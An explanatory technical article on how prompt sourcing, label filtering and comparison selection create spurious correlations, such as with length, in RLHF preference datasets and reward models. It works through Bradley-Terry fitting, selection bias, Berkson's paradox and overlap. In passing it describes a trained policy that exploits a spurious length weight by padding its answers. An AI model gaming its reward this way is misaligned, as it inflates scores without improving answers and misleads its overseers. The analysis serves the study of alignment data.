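# How data collection procedures create spurious correlations in preference datasets

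## What is a preference dataset, and when is a correlation in it spurious?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between responses from AI language models. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a rater preferred. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

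The labels should measure quality, which may mean helpfulness, correctness or another property the developer chooses. But responses of the same quality can differ in surface features such as length, formatting and tone. If long responses win more often than short ones, a reward model may learn to score length itself. Sometimes raters do want longer responses, but in other cases they don't care about length, and the association comes from how the dataset's creators chose the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the comparisons to label and the labels to discard.

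### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but that single label doesn't separate the answer's correctness from its length (about thirty words against two), its full sentences, or its caveat.

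Preference data goes through several steps before it is used to train a reward model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) document these steps unusually well for an open dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 comparisons built at NVIDIA. They took their prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, sampling one by language and the other by topic and complexity. For *Llama 2* (2023), by contrast, Meta asked annotators to write a prompt and then judge the responses to it. For each HelpSteer3 prompt, two different models from a list of 17 wrote a response, and the team removed tasks with unsafe content. Three to five annotators then scored each pair from −3 (first response much better) to +3 (second response much better). The scale had no zero, though annotators could declare both responses invalid.

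The team then removed any comparison that received even one "neither is valid" vote. For the rest, it kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the comparison if even those differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to a whole number. Say five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. The team would keep +2, +2 and +1, whose average rounds to +2, so the second response wins comfortably. If only three annotators score a pair and give +1, +1 and −1, the average rounds to zero and the record counts as a tie, even though two of the three preferred the second response. The team did not use ties to train the reward model. Meta filtered more strictly for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained only on pairs whose winner an annotator had called "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses.

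Only a winner and a loser remain. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winner need not be good in any absolute sense. If both responses are wrong, the label marks the less wrong one.

### From labels to rewards

To turn wins and losses into scores, the standard approach assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

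Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\succ$ means "beats". The reward $r(x,y)$ is an unobserved number for how much the rater values response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, so the log-odds of preferring one response equal its reward minus the other's. If the gap is 0, each response wins 50% of the time. The higher-reward response wins 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

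Training looks for a reward function that makes the recorded labels likely, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta$ is the reward that the model assigns with those parameters. If the model puts the actual winner ahead by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it puts the loser ahead by 1, the comparison adds 1.31. Only gaps matter. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would change nothing, so pairwise data can never reveal a reward's absolute level.

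Liu and colleagues show how surface features enter a reward model, using a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Fitting this reward amounts to a logistic regression of the label on the differences between the two responses' features. If length is one of the features, its weight will move away from zero whenever the difference in length helps predict the label beyond what the other features predict, regardless of why it helps. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) likewise note, in a footnote to *What's In My Human Feedback?*, that a model can learn the features they find in preference data even if those features don't cause anyone's preference.

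In the last step the developer trains the language model, or policy, $\pi$ against the fitted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The expectation runs over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. A mistaken weight on length now lets the policy earn reward by writing longer responses.

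### The factor that usually goes missing

Movva and colleagues write a preference dataset as draws from a product of three distributions. With $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses and $\ell$ for the label, it reads

$$p(x)\; p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\; p(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A person or a program supplies a prompt, one or more models supply the responses, and a rater supplies the label. Separating these parts helps show what a dataset can measure. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, no number of labels could show whether raters like long answers.

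It describes the comparisons that somebody collected, though, and a reward model trains on the ones that somebody kept. Let $S=1$ mean that a record makes it into the final dataset, and let $s(x,y_1,y_2,\ell)$ be its selection probability, the chance of making it. Then the training data follow

$$p(x,y_1,y_2,\ell \mid S=1) = \frac{p(x)\; p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\; p(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)\; s(x,y_1,y_2,\ell)}{P(S=1)}$$

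where the denominator is just the overall share of records that survive. If every record has the same chance, $s$ cancels and the three-part product was right all along. It rarely is the same. In both HelpSteer3-Preference and Llama 3 the selection probability depends on the label itself (taking $\ell$ to include how strong the preference was), since a near-tie has no chance of reaching the reward model.

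Some recent work does include this factor. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), a paper on spending a limited labelling budget, treats the choice of which items to label as a missing-data problem. Its selection probabilities depend on features that are visible before labelling. Statisticians call this "missing at random", meaning that among items with the same visible features, the unseen answer has no bearing on whether an item gets a label. This condition is harder to meet in real usage logs. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as a user copying a response. It models a recorded copy as $Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$, where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the response and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. Users often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a conversational reply, even one they enjoyed.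 Anyone who counted uncopied responses as disliked would therefore wrongly conclude that people prefer an encyclopaedic style to a conversational one.

### What makes a correlation spurious

The definition rests on an intervention. Take a comparison, change the length of one response and hold its quality fixed. If the response's chance of winning stays where it was, then any association between length and the label in the dataset is a spurious correlation. In symbols, with $do(\cdot)$ for setting a variable by hand instead of merely observing it:

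$$P(\text{win}\mid do(\text{long}),\, \text{quality}) = P(\text{win}\mid do(\text{short}),\, \text{quality})$$

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the same kind of test to trained models. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone would not change its output. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, extend this to reward models. They define the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward when only that attribute changes, and contrast this with simply comparing average rewards for responses with and without the attribute. If the negative responses in a test set also contain more typos, this simple comparison can show an effect of sentiment even for a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment. Changing only the attribute tests whether a reward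 model has absorbed a correlation from the dataset, but whether that correlation is spurious depends on how raters would respond to the same change.

Now suppose the longer response wins 60 out of 100 comparisons. There are at least three ways to get that number.

- **Raters like length.** Show them two equally good answers and the longer one still wins about 60 times in 100. This is a real preference. A developer may not want to cater to it, but there is nothing spurious about it.
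- **Longer responses happen to be better.** A complete answer usually takes room, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give responses that are both complete and succinct as an example of a combination that data will rarely contain. Raters reward completeness, and length comes along with it. Between equally good answers the longer one wins 50 times in 100.
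- **The procedure linked the two.** The team collected 120 comparisons, of which longer and shorter responses won 60 each. A quality check then threw out records whose winning response ran to fewer than fifty words, and this removed 20 of the shorter winners. That leaves 60 wins for length out of 100.

Only the association that arises through quality and the one the procedure created are spurious in the sense used here. If longer responses are better, length is a useful guide as long as new responses come from similar models, but it fails once a model learns to pad its responses. The association created by the fifty-word check was false even for the comparisons the team had collected.

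Deciding whether a correlation is spurious takes some judgement. Adding a missing step to a recipe makes it longer and also better, so length can affect the label through quality. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review that readers then find more helpful, and they leave each analyst to decide whether to count the effect as spurious. Here we hold quality fixed, so we attribute such an effect to quality rather than to length. Researchers also disagree about whether length itself matters. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length among the factors that do not influence the true reward, without first examining what any rater prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness as an example of something users do value, with a best level that differs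 between summaries and creative writing. Their view seems the safer starting point, since it leaves open what raters prefer.

### Confounders and colliders

Veitch and colleagues name two mechanisms, a common cause and selection, that can make a feature correlate with a label when neither affects the other. Causal graphs can represent both, with an arrow from one variable to another meaning that the first affects the second.

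A confounder is a common cause. In its causal graph, arrows run from the confounder to quality and to length, and from quality to the label. No arrow runs from length to the label, but the two still correlate because length is evidence about the confounder, which affects the label through quality.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this graph. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. The simulated preference is twice the content quality plus noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model is trained on the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content quality, and it learns a positive weight for length.

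Length gets a weight in this prediction only because content is measured with error. Suppose content and length each equal engagement plus independent noise, and every source of variation, including the measurement error, has variance 1. The best linear prediction of the preference then gives the content measurement a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4, because length provides some of the information about content that the measurement misses. Without measurement error, the weights would be 2 and 0.

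A collider is a common effect of two variables, so a causal graph shows an arrow from each pointing into it. Here, quality and length both affect whether a response stays in the dataset. The two may be unrelated among all generated responses but become related among those that stayed. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a methods article from medical research, explains that an analyst can cause bias by failing to condition on a confounder or by conditioning on a collider. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a fixed value. It need not be deliberate, since anyone who trains on the final dataset has already conditioned on $S=1$.

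### Berkson's example

Suppose that out of 100 responses, 25 are good and short, 25 good and long, 25 bad and short, and 25 bad and long. Quality and length are independent, so knowing a response's length doesn't help predict its quality. Now suppose we discard the 25 responses that are neither good nor long.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 25 kept | 25 kept |
| Bad | 25 discarded | 25 kept |

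Among the 75 responses that remain, all of the short ones and half of the long ones are good. We code good and long as 1, and bad and short as 0. Two thirds of the kept responses are good, two thirds are long, and one third are both. The covariance is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 = -\tfrac19$ and each variance is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac29$, so the correlation is $-0.5$, even though nobody disliked long responses and no model wrote them worse than short ones.

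The same pattern appears in the labels. When a rater who cares only about quality compares a short survivor with a long one, the long response is bad half the time, and the short one wins. The other half of the time, both are good and the rater sees a tie, so the long response can win only through tie-breaking. If the rater breaks ties by flipping a coin, the short response wins 75% of these comparisons.

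The example is named after Berkson, who warned in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) against drawing conclusions about diseases from hospital patients. Some doctors at the time were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes because they believed that gall bladder disease and diabetes went together. Downey retells the argument with simplified numbers in *Jumping to Conclusions*. In a population of a million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, independently. Each condition gives a person a 5% chance of entering the hospital sample, and people with neither condition have a 1% chance. Within the sample, 5.7% of the diabetics have an inflamed gall bladder, compared with 13.4% of everyone else.

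Both of these selection rules produce a negative correlation, but other rules can produce a positive one or none. For example, a filter against rambling could instead remove the long bad responses from the four groups of 25. Every remaining long response would then be good, as would half of the short ones, and the correlation would be $+0.5$. Removing half of the bad responses regardless of length would leave the correlation at zero.

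A short formula covers all of these cases. When quality and length start out independent, their odds ratio among the kept responses is

$$\frac{s_{\text{good, long}}\; s_{\text{bad, short}}}{s_{\text{good, short}}\; s_{\text{bad, long}}}$$

where each $s$ is the selection probability for that kind of response. Below 1 the correlation is negative, above 1 it is positive, and at exactly 1 there is none. The last case occurs when the selection probability is one number for quality multiplied by another for length. In the hospital example the ratio is $0.0975 \times 0.01 / (0.05 \times 0.05) = 0.39$, where 0.0975 is the chance for someone with both diseases. Raise the chance for people with neither disease from 1% to 4% and the ratio becomes 1.56, so that the same two unrelated diseases would seem to go together.

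## When does selecting data change what a reward model learns?

Discarding 25 of the 100 responses in Berkson's example made short answers better on average than long ones, but it didn't change how a rater would judge any particular pair. A reward model estimates the odds that a rater will prefer one response in a pair to the other. A selection rule can therefore distort the mix of responses in a dataset without biasing those estimates. They become biased when a record's chance of staying in the dataset depends on which response won.

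### The selection term

Write $c = (x, y_1, y_2)$ for a comparison, and let $\ell = 1$ if the first response won and $\ell = 2$ if the second did. As before, $S = 1$ marks a record that stays in the dataset, and $s(c,\ell)$ is its selection probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first response won, given that the record stayed, is

$$P(\ell=1\mid c, S=1) = \frac{P(\ell=1\mid c)\; s(c,1)}{P(S=1\mid c)}$$

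The formula for $\ell=2$ has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other and taking logs gives

$$\log\frac{P(\ell=1\mid c,S=1)}{P(\ell=2\mid c,S=1)} = \log\frac{P(\ell=1\mid c)}{P(\ell=2\mid c)} + \log\frac{s(c,1)}{s(c,2)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first part of the right-hand side is the raters' reward gap, $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The other part is the selection term, $b(c)$. A reward model trained on the records kept after selection estimates their sum.

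The fifty-word check from the previous section removed 20 of the 60 shorter winners and none of the 60 longer ones. If the longer response is listed first, $s(c,1)=1$ and $s(c,2)=2/3$ on average, so the selection term is $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. The raters' own log-odds were 0, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.41, which is a 60% win rate for the longer response. With 120,000 comparisons instead of 120, it would learn the same gap more precisely.

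### What the rule depends on

If selection depends only on the comparison, then $s(c,1)=s(c,2)$ and the selection term is zero. A developer can drop every request for a poem, or label only pairs whose lengths differ a lot, without changing the odds for each remaining comparison. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the raters' rewards will recover them over the range of comparisons that remain. However, selection can depend on the outcome even when the rule doesn't use the labels. If a developer drops hasty raters, and they choose differently from careful ones, a record's chance of being kept depends on which response won.

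Now suppose the rule depends only on the label. A team keeps every record in which the first response won and half of those in which the second won, so the selection term is $\log 2 = 0.69$ for every comparison. Epidemiologists deliberately sample this way in case-control studies. They recruit people who already have a disease and a similar number who don't, which makes the disease far more common in the study than in the population. Prentice and Pyke proved in 1979 that logistic regression on such data still estimates the effect of each risk factor correctly, and that only the intercept, the constant in the regression, is wrong.

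Reward models usually have no intercept, because their loss compares a winner with a loser and ignores which one the rater saw first. The missing intercept does no harm if the team randomised the order, because the rule was then as likely to help each response as to hurt it. But if responses from a new model always appeared first and were always longer by about the same amount, the fit can only account for the 0.69 through the features that set those responses apart, including length.

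A rule can also use both the comparison and the label. Even this can be harmless: if $s(c,\ell)$ is one number for the comparison multiplied by another for the label, the first cancels and the selection term is again a constant. Harm comes from rules that treat a win by one sort of response differently from a win by another. Suppose a record survives with probability $u(y_w)\,v(y_l)$, where $u$ depends on the winner and $v$ on the loser. Then

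$$b(c) = h(y_1) - h(y_2), \qquad h(y) = \log u(y) - \log v(y)$$

which has exactly the form of a Bradley–Terry reward gap. The reward model learns $r+h$, and it fits the data perfectly well.

Suppose a reviewer throws out 30% of the records with an informal winner and keeps the rest. Then $h$ is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ for informal responses and 0 for formal ones, so between two equally good responses, the formal one appears to win 59% of the time. Testing on held-out records won't reveal the error if they went through the same review. If the reviewer had also thrown out 30% of the records with an informal loser, there would be less data, but $u$ and $v$ would be equal and $h$ would be zero everywhere, so the selection wouldn't bias the reward model.

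### Why a rule that ignores the labels can still do harm

If the selection term is zero, the odds for each comparison are correct. The reward model still estimates those odds from text, and its errors depend on which comparisons the team kept.

Take the quality gap $Q$ and the length gap $L$ between the two responses in a comparison, each scaled to have variance 1. Raters respond to $Q$ alone. Among all the comparisons the team could have labelled, $Q$ and $L$ are unrelated, but the team's choice of comparisons leaves a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$. The model sees only a noisy measurement of quality, $M = Q + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $v = 0.5$. (A real reward model sees the whole text, but it has to judge correctness from that text and will sometimes get it wrong.) The best linear prediction of $Q$ from $M$ and $L$ has the weights

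$$w_M = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2} = \frac{0.64}{1.14} = 0.56, \qquad w_L = \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2} = \frac{0.30}{1.14} = 0.26$$

Length gets a weight of 0.26, although its true weight is zero. In the previous section's simulation, hidden user engagement was a confounder that produced a similar false weight. Here, selecting the comparisons is enough to produce one. Without that selection, $\rho$ and the length weight would both be zero.

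In a logistic regression on win-or-lose labels, the two weights shrink slightly, to about 0.53 and 0.25. If two responses have the same measured quality but one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one has a predicted win rate of about 56%. That prediction is correct for the selected data, where the longer response is actually better on average, but not for padded answers. The formula for $w_L$ doesn't contain the number of comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind won't reduce the length weight. Measuring quality better will reduce it, to 0.08 when the noise has variance 0.1. With the original noise and a correlation of 0.9, the length weight rises to 0.65, more than twice the weight on measured quality.

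Selection also changes what a reward model learns when the model is too simple to represent the raters' rewards. Such a model fits the best compromise across its training comparisons, so changing the mix changes the compromise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a property of the prompt, such as the type of task, cancels out of a comparison only if it adds the same amount to both responses' rewards, and they think it rarely does. Suppose being longer changes a response's log-odds of winning by $+1$ for creative writing and $-1$ for summaries. A model with a single length weight learns 0 from an even mix. If the team keeps four creative prompts for every summary prompt, the longer response wins 64% of comparisons and the model learns $+0.57$, which is too low for creative writing and has the wrong sign for summaries. A model with a separate length weight for each task would learn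 $+1$ and $-1$ from either dataset.

Finally, the selected data may contain too few comparisons that separate quality from length. Even with perfect measurement and the right kind of model, the sampling variance of each weight is roughly proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and length. This factor is 1.6 when $\rho$ is 0.6 and 5.3 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

### Overlap

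Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the conditions a preference dataset must meet for a reward model to predict choices between responses nobody has compared. They use the framework that statisticians apply to medical treatments. The comparison is the treatment, the label is the outcome, and each person has a potential label for every comparison they might have seen.

Under three assumptions, the average label for a comparison equals the average label people would give if somebody assigned that comparison to them. Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice this person would make when shown this comparison. Unconfoundedness means that people's potential labels are independent of the comparisons they receive. This assumption can fail when users write their own prompts. Positivity means that every possible comparison has some chance of appearing.

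No dataset of text can satisfy positivity, because almost all possible responses will never appear in it. Two assumptions about features can replace it. Under latent sufficiency, the reward depends on the text only through underlying features, such as topic, correctness and style. Under latent overlap, every combination of those features, across the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. One can then predict the label for an unseen pair by averaging the labels of observed pairs with the same features. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and data from several sources may allow weaker ones.

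In this scheme, the selection term represents a failure of unconfoundedness. A team that assigns comparisons to raters completely at random satisfies the assumption in the data it collects. But if it then discards records by a rule that uses both the comparison and the label, raters' potential labels are no longer independent of the comparison among the records that remain. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) makes the general point that randomised experiments don't remove selection bias.

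Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much thin overlap matters using UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses with AI-assigned scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and computed each label from it, breaking ties at random. They then drew training sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the gaps in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The draw depended only on the scores, so the selection term was zero throughout. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed text representations from Llama-3-8B and did not receive the scores as input.

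They tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training set, and on shifted comparisons in which the two qualities always favoured different responses, which gave a correlation of $-0.8$.

| Training correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unshifted test data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, shifted test data | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

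The shifted comparisons were inherently harder, since even the model trained without any correlation lost 4.8 points on them. The model trained at a correlation of 0.9 lost 9.8 points, so the training correlation accounts for about five points of that loss. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so training on the unmodified dataset would involve a correlation close to the one in the third column.

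When one response is better on both qualities, any reward with positive weights ranks it higher. So only comparisons in which each response is better on one quality show how much each quality counts. If the differences between responses on the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such comparisons is $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which falls from 50% with no correlation to 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

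Both qualities in this experiment affected the reward, so it shows a model confusing two relevant qualities rather than rewarding an irrelevant one. The same geometry would apply to length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the loss statistical because every kind of comparison still occurred, so unlimited data would identify the right reward. That may be only part of the explanation. The model had to infer truthfulness and instruction-following from fixed text representations, and it never reached 70% accuracy even on familiar data, partly because of the coin flips. If the representations capture the two qualities imperfectly, some of the loss is measurement error and would remain however large the dataset. Repeating the experiment with training sets of several sizes would separate the two explanations.

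### When does more data fail to help?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, they argue that ordinary preference training gives spurious features a weight under almost any conditions, causing errors that more data cannot remove. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their linear setting, an ordinary reward model is a special case, and the formulas below are for that case.

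They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its true value, and spurious ones, which they assume don't affect preferences. Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. Let $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_L$ be the winner's value minus the loser's, with averages $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_L$, and write $A = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]$, $B = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_L^2]$ and $K = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q\Delta_L]$. If predicted reward gaps are small, a straight line approximates the sigmoid well: $\sigma(z)\approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for gaps up to 1. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero then gives

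$$A\,w_Q + K\,w_L = 2\mu_Q, \qquad K\,w_Q + B\,w_L = 2\mu_L$$

and solving for the weight on length,

$$w_L = \frac{2\,(A\mu_L - K\mu_Q)}{AB-K^2}$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_L$ mean spurious bias, which appears when winners are longer than losers on average. They call the part with $K$ correlation leakage, because weight that belongs to quality leaks to length when the two gaps correlate. They prove that if either $\mu_L$ or $K$ is nonzero, then $w_L$ is "generically" nonzero too. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the two parts can cancel exactly, but they disregard this case because it happens for only a vanishingly small fraction of combinations of $\mu$, $A$, $B$ and $K$.

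Those quantities can't vary freely, however, because the same labels produce both averages. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $w$ per unit of quality and nothing for length. For a comparison with quality gap $Q$ and length gap $L$ (first response minus second), the first response wins with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{wQ}{4}$. Its chance of winning minus its chance of losing is therefore $\tfrac{wQ}{2}$, and averaging over comparisons gives

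$$\mu_Q = \tfrac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[Q^2] = \tfrac{w}{2}A, \qquad \mu_L = \tfrac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[QL] = \tfrac{w}{2}K$$

When we substitute these into the formula for $w_L$, the numerator becomes proportional to $AK - KA = 0$. This holds for any values of $A$, $B$, $K$ and $w$, and the weight on quality is exactly $w$. For example, with $A=B=1$, $K=0.6$ and $w=0.4$, winners are better by 0.2 on average and longer by 0.12, and $0.12 - 0.6\times 0.2 = 0$.

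This result doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation. An exact logistic regression can also represent the raters' true reward, and that reward is its unique best fit as long as the length gap isn't a fixed multiple of the quality gap. The theorem is therefore correct as a statement about arbitrary averages and correlations, but its "generic" case excludes every dataset in which raters follow a Bradley–Terry model in the causal features, the reward model measures those features exactly, and no filter has used the labels.

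The formula still shows what breaks the cancellation. If we keep the same numbers, add a selection term of 0.1 per unit of length, and assume the filter leaves the spread of the gaps unchanged, the averages become 0.23 for quality and 0.17 for length. Then $w_L = 2(0.17-0.138)/0.64 = 0.1$, so the reward model learns the selection term. If we instead leave the labels alone and measure quality with noise of variance 0.5, $A$ rises to 1.5 and neither average changes. Then $w_L$ becomes 0.105, which is the true weight of 0.4 multiplied by the earlier 0.26.

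Stopping training too early also leaves a weight on length. Moya and colleagues show that the first gradient step raises the weight on any feature whose average differs between winners and losers. When the parts cancel, later steps have to lower it again. A penalty on large weights can likewise keep the model from reaching the true reward, shifting some of the weight on quality to a correlated feature.

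Most of the paper's simulations that produce a spurious weight either contain one of these ingredients or use raters who do care about the "spurious" feature. In the linear simulation that matches the theory most closely, labels depend on all the features, including the spurious ones, which contradicts the assumption about raters' preferences. Of the three ways of generating data compared in a separate test, one draws the winner-minus-loser gaps directly from a normal distribution with an arbitrary average, so no rater is involved, and another uses raters who care about both sets of features.

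In the remaining version, raters care only about the causal features, which correlate with the spurious ones. The weight on the spurious features rises, then drifts downward, and is still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to reward gaps that have grown too large for the approximation, but for normally distributed features the cancellation holds however large the gaps are. Training may instead have stopped too soon, since we would expect a rise and then a decline if early steps created a weight that later steps were removing. At their learning rate, with gaps of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.75 (a value from another of their simulations), about 30% of an early error would remain after 15,000 steps in the direction that training corrects most slowly.

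Their neural-network experiment shows a persistent error more clearly. Each of ten causal features equals the response's true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, while a spurious shortcut tracks quality with noise of only 0.15. The labels depend on true quality. When the test data reversed the spurious correlations, the network picked the better response only about 25% of the time, and enlarging the training set to as many as 128,000 comparisons didn't fix this. The cause is measurement error in the causal features, which made each of them a much worse guide to quality than the shortcut.

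In a test closer to practice, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, on 5,000 choices between hotels, where the better hotel depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant features such as lobby size and building age correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's true value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when that correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. The labels followed true value, so raters' tastes did not contribute to the drop. The likely causes are limited overlap and the difficulty of working out a hotel's value from a description. The test used only one training set size, so it can't show whether more data would have helped.

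In a small reward-model example with no overlap, the spurious feature changes only when a particular causal feature does. The data then determine that the two weights sum to 0.1, but not how to divide that sum between them. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05, regardless of the number of comparisons.

One linear simulation is harder to explain. Its labels depend only on the causal features, so a logistic regression should ignore the spurious ones. Yet accuracy levels off just below chance when the spurious features change sign. Perhaps the simulation generated the spurious features from the label itself, so that they carried information that the causal features lacked.

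The paper's other main result concerns what happens after training, when the reward model meets data from a different source. Moya and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the sum of two terms. The estimation term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, apart from a small contribution from regularisation. The shift term doesn't depend on $n$ at all. If the statistics for quality stay the same, the change in the training objective is approximately

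$$\tfrac12\, w_L\,\big(\mu_L^{\text{new}} - \mu_L^{\text{train}}\big)$$

so a spurious weight does harm only if the relation between length and winning changes, as it does once a language model pads its answers.

This decomposition is sound, but the shift term matters only if something makes the learned weight differ from the raters' own even with unlimited data. Selection that depends on both the comparison and its label does this, as do measurement error, an overly simple model, and a complete lack of overlap. Thin overlap alone does not, so more comparisons of the same kind will eventually help, although collecting the scarce kinds is cheaper.

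### Can the raters' preferences be recovered?

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out when an analyst can recover a conditional probability from selected data. Their method adds the selection variable $S$ to the causal graph, with an arrow into it from everything that affects selection. The selected records alone are enough to recover the probability of a label given the comparison exactly when the graph implies that $S$ is independent of the label given the comparison. In that case, the selection term is zero.

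The condition is complete, meaning that when it fails, no statistical method can recover the probability without further data or assumptions. For example, a real preference for length and the fifty-word check each produce the 60-to-40 record, and the final dataset looks the same either way.

If selection depends only on the label, an analyst can't recover the win rates but can still recover the odds ratios between comparisons, which are enough to estimate the slopes of a logistic regression. Bareinboim and Pearl extended such results to more general graphs and described what an analyst must know about the selection to use them.

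Where selection depends on both, outside information can still help. The simplest kind is the selection probabilities. If the team knows $s(c,1)$ and $s(c,2)$, it can subtract the selection term from the fitted log-odds, or weight each surviving record by the inverse of its selection probability. Both corrections require that every relevant kind of record had some chance of surviving. If a filter removed every win by a short response, the selection term is infinite and no records of those wins remain to be weighted.

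Bareinboim and colleagues also cover the case in which an analyst has unselected data on only some of the variables. Suppose that once we know some variable $z$, a record's survival no longer depends on its label. Then

$$P(\ell\mid c) = \sum_z P(\ell\mid c, z, S=1)\,P(z\mid c)$$

The selected records supply the first factor, and the second has to come from data that nobody filtered. Return to the rule that drops hasty raters. Say half of all raters are hasty and choose the longer of two responses 70% of the time, while careful raters choose it 50% of the time, so the overall rate is 60%. The team keeps every label from careful raters but only one in five from hasty ones. In the final dataset the longer response wins 53% of the time, which corresponds to a selection term of $-0.27$. If the team also logged how many raters of each kind it started with, it can restore the even weights: $0.5\times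 0.7 + 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.6$. (It may prefer the careful raters' 50%, but then it has decided whose preferences to measure.)

Estimating the effect of length, rather than predicting a label, also requires removing confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues give a condition for adjusting for confounding and selection at once. In the simplest version, the adjustment variables must block the paths by which a common cause links length to the label and, together with length, must make the label independent of selection. The analyst then averages over those variables using their distribution before selection. If quality meets both requirements, for instance, the analyst compares long and short responses at each level of quality and weights the levels by how common they were among all the responses the team generated. This requires a record of the quality of the discarded responses, and at least some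 long and short retained responses at every level.

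## How do the prompts shape what the labels seem to say?

Preference datasets rarely record why a person wrote a prompt, though that reason can affect both the prompt and the label. Without a record of this common cause, analysts can't adjust for it. Someone who wants a violent story asks for one and votes against the model that declines. A crowdworker testing a model's safety may send nearly the same request and then mark the story as the harmful response. As a result, two datasets with similar prompts can label refusals in opposite ways.

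### Where prompts come from

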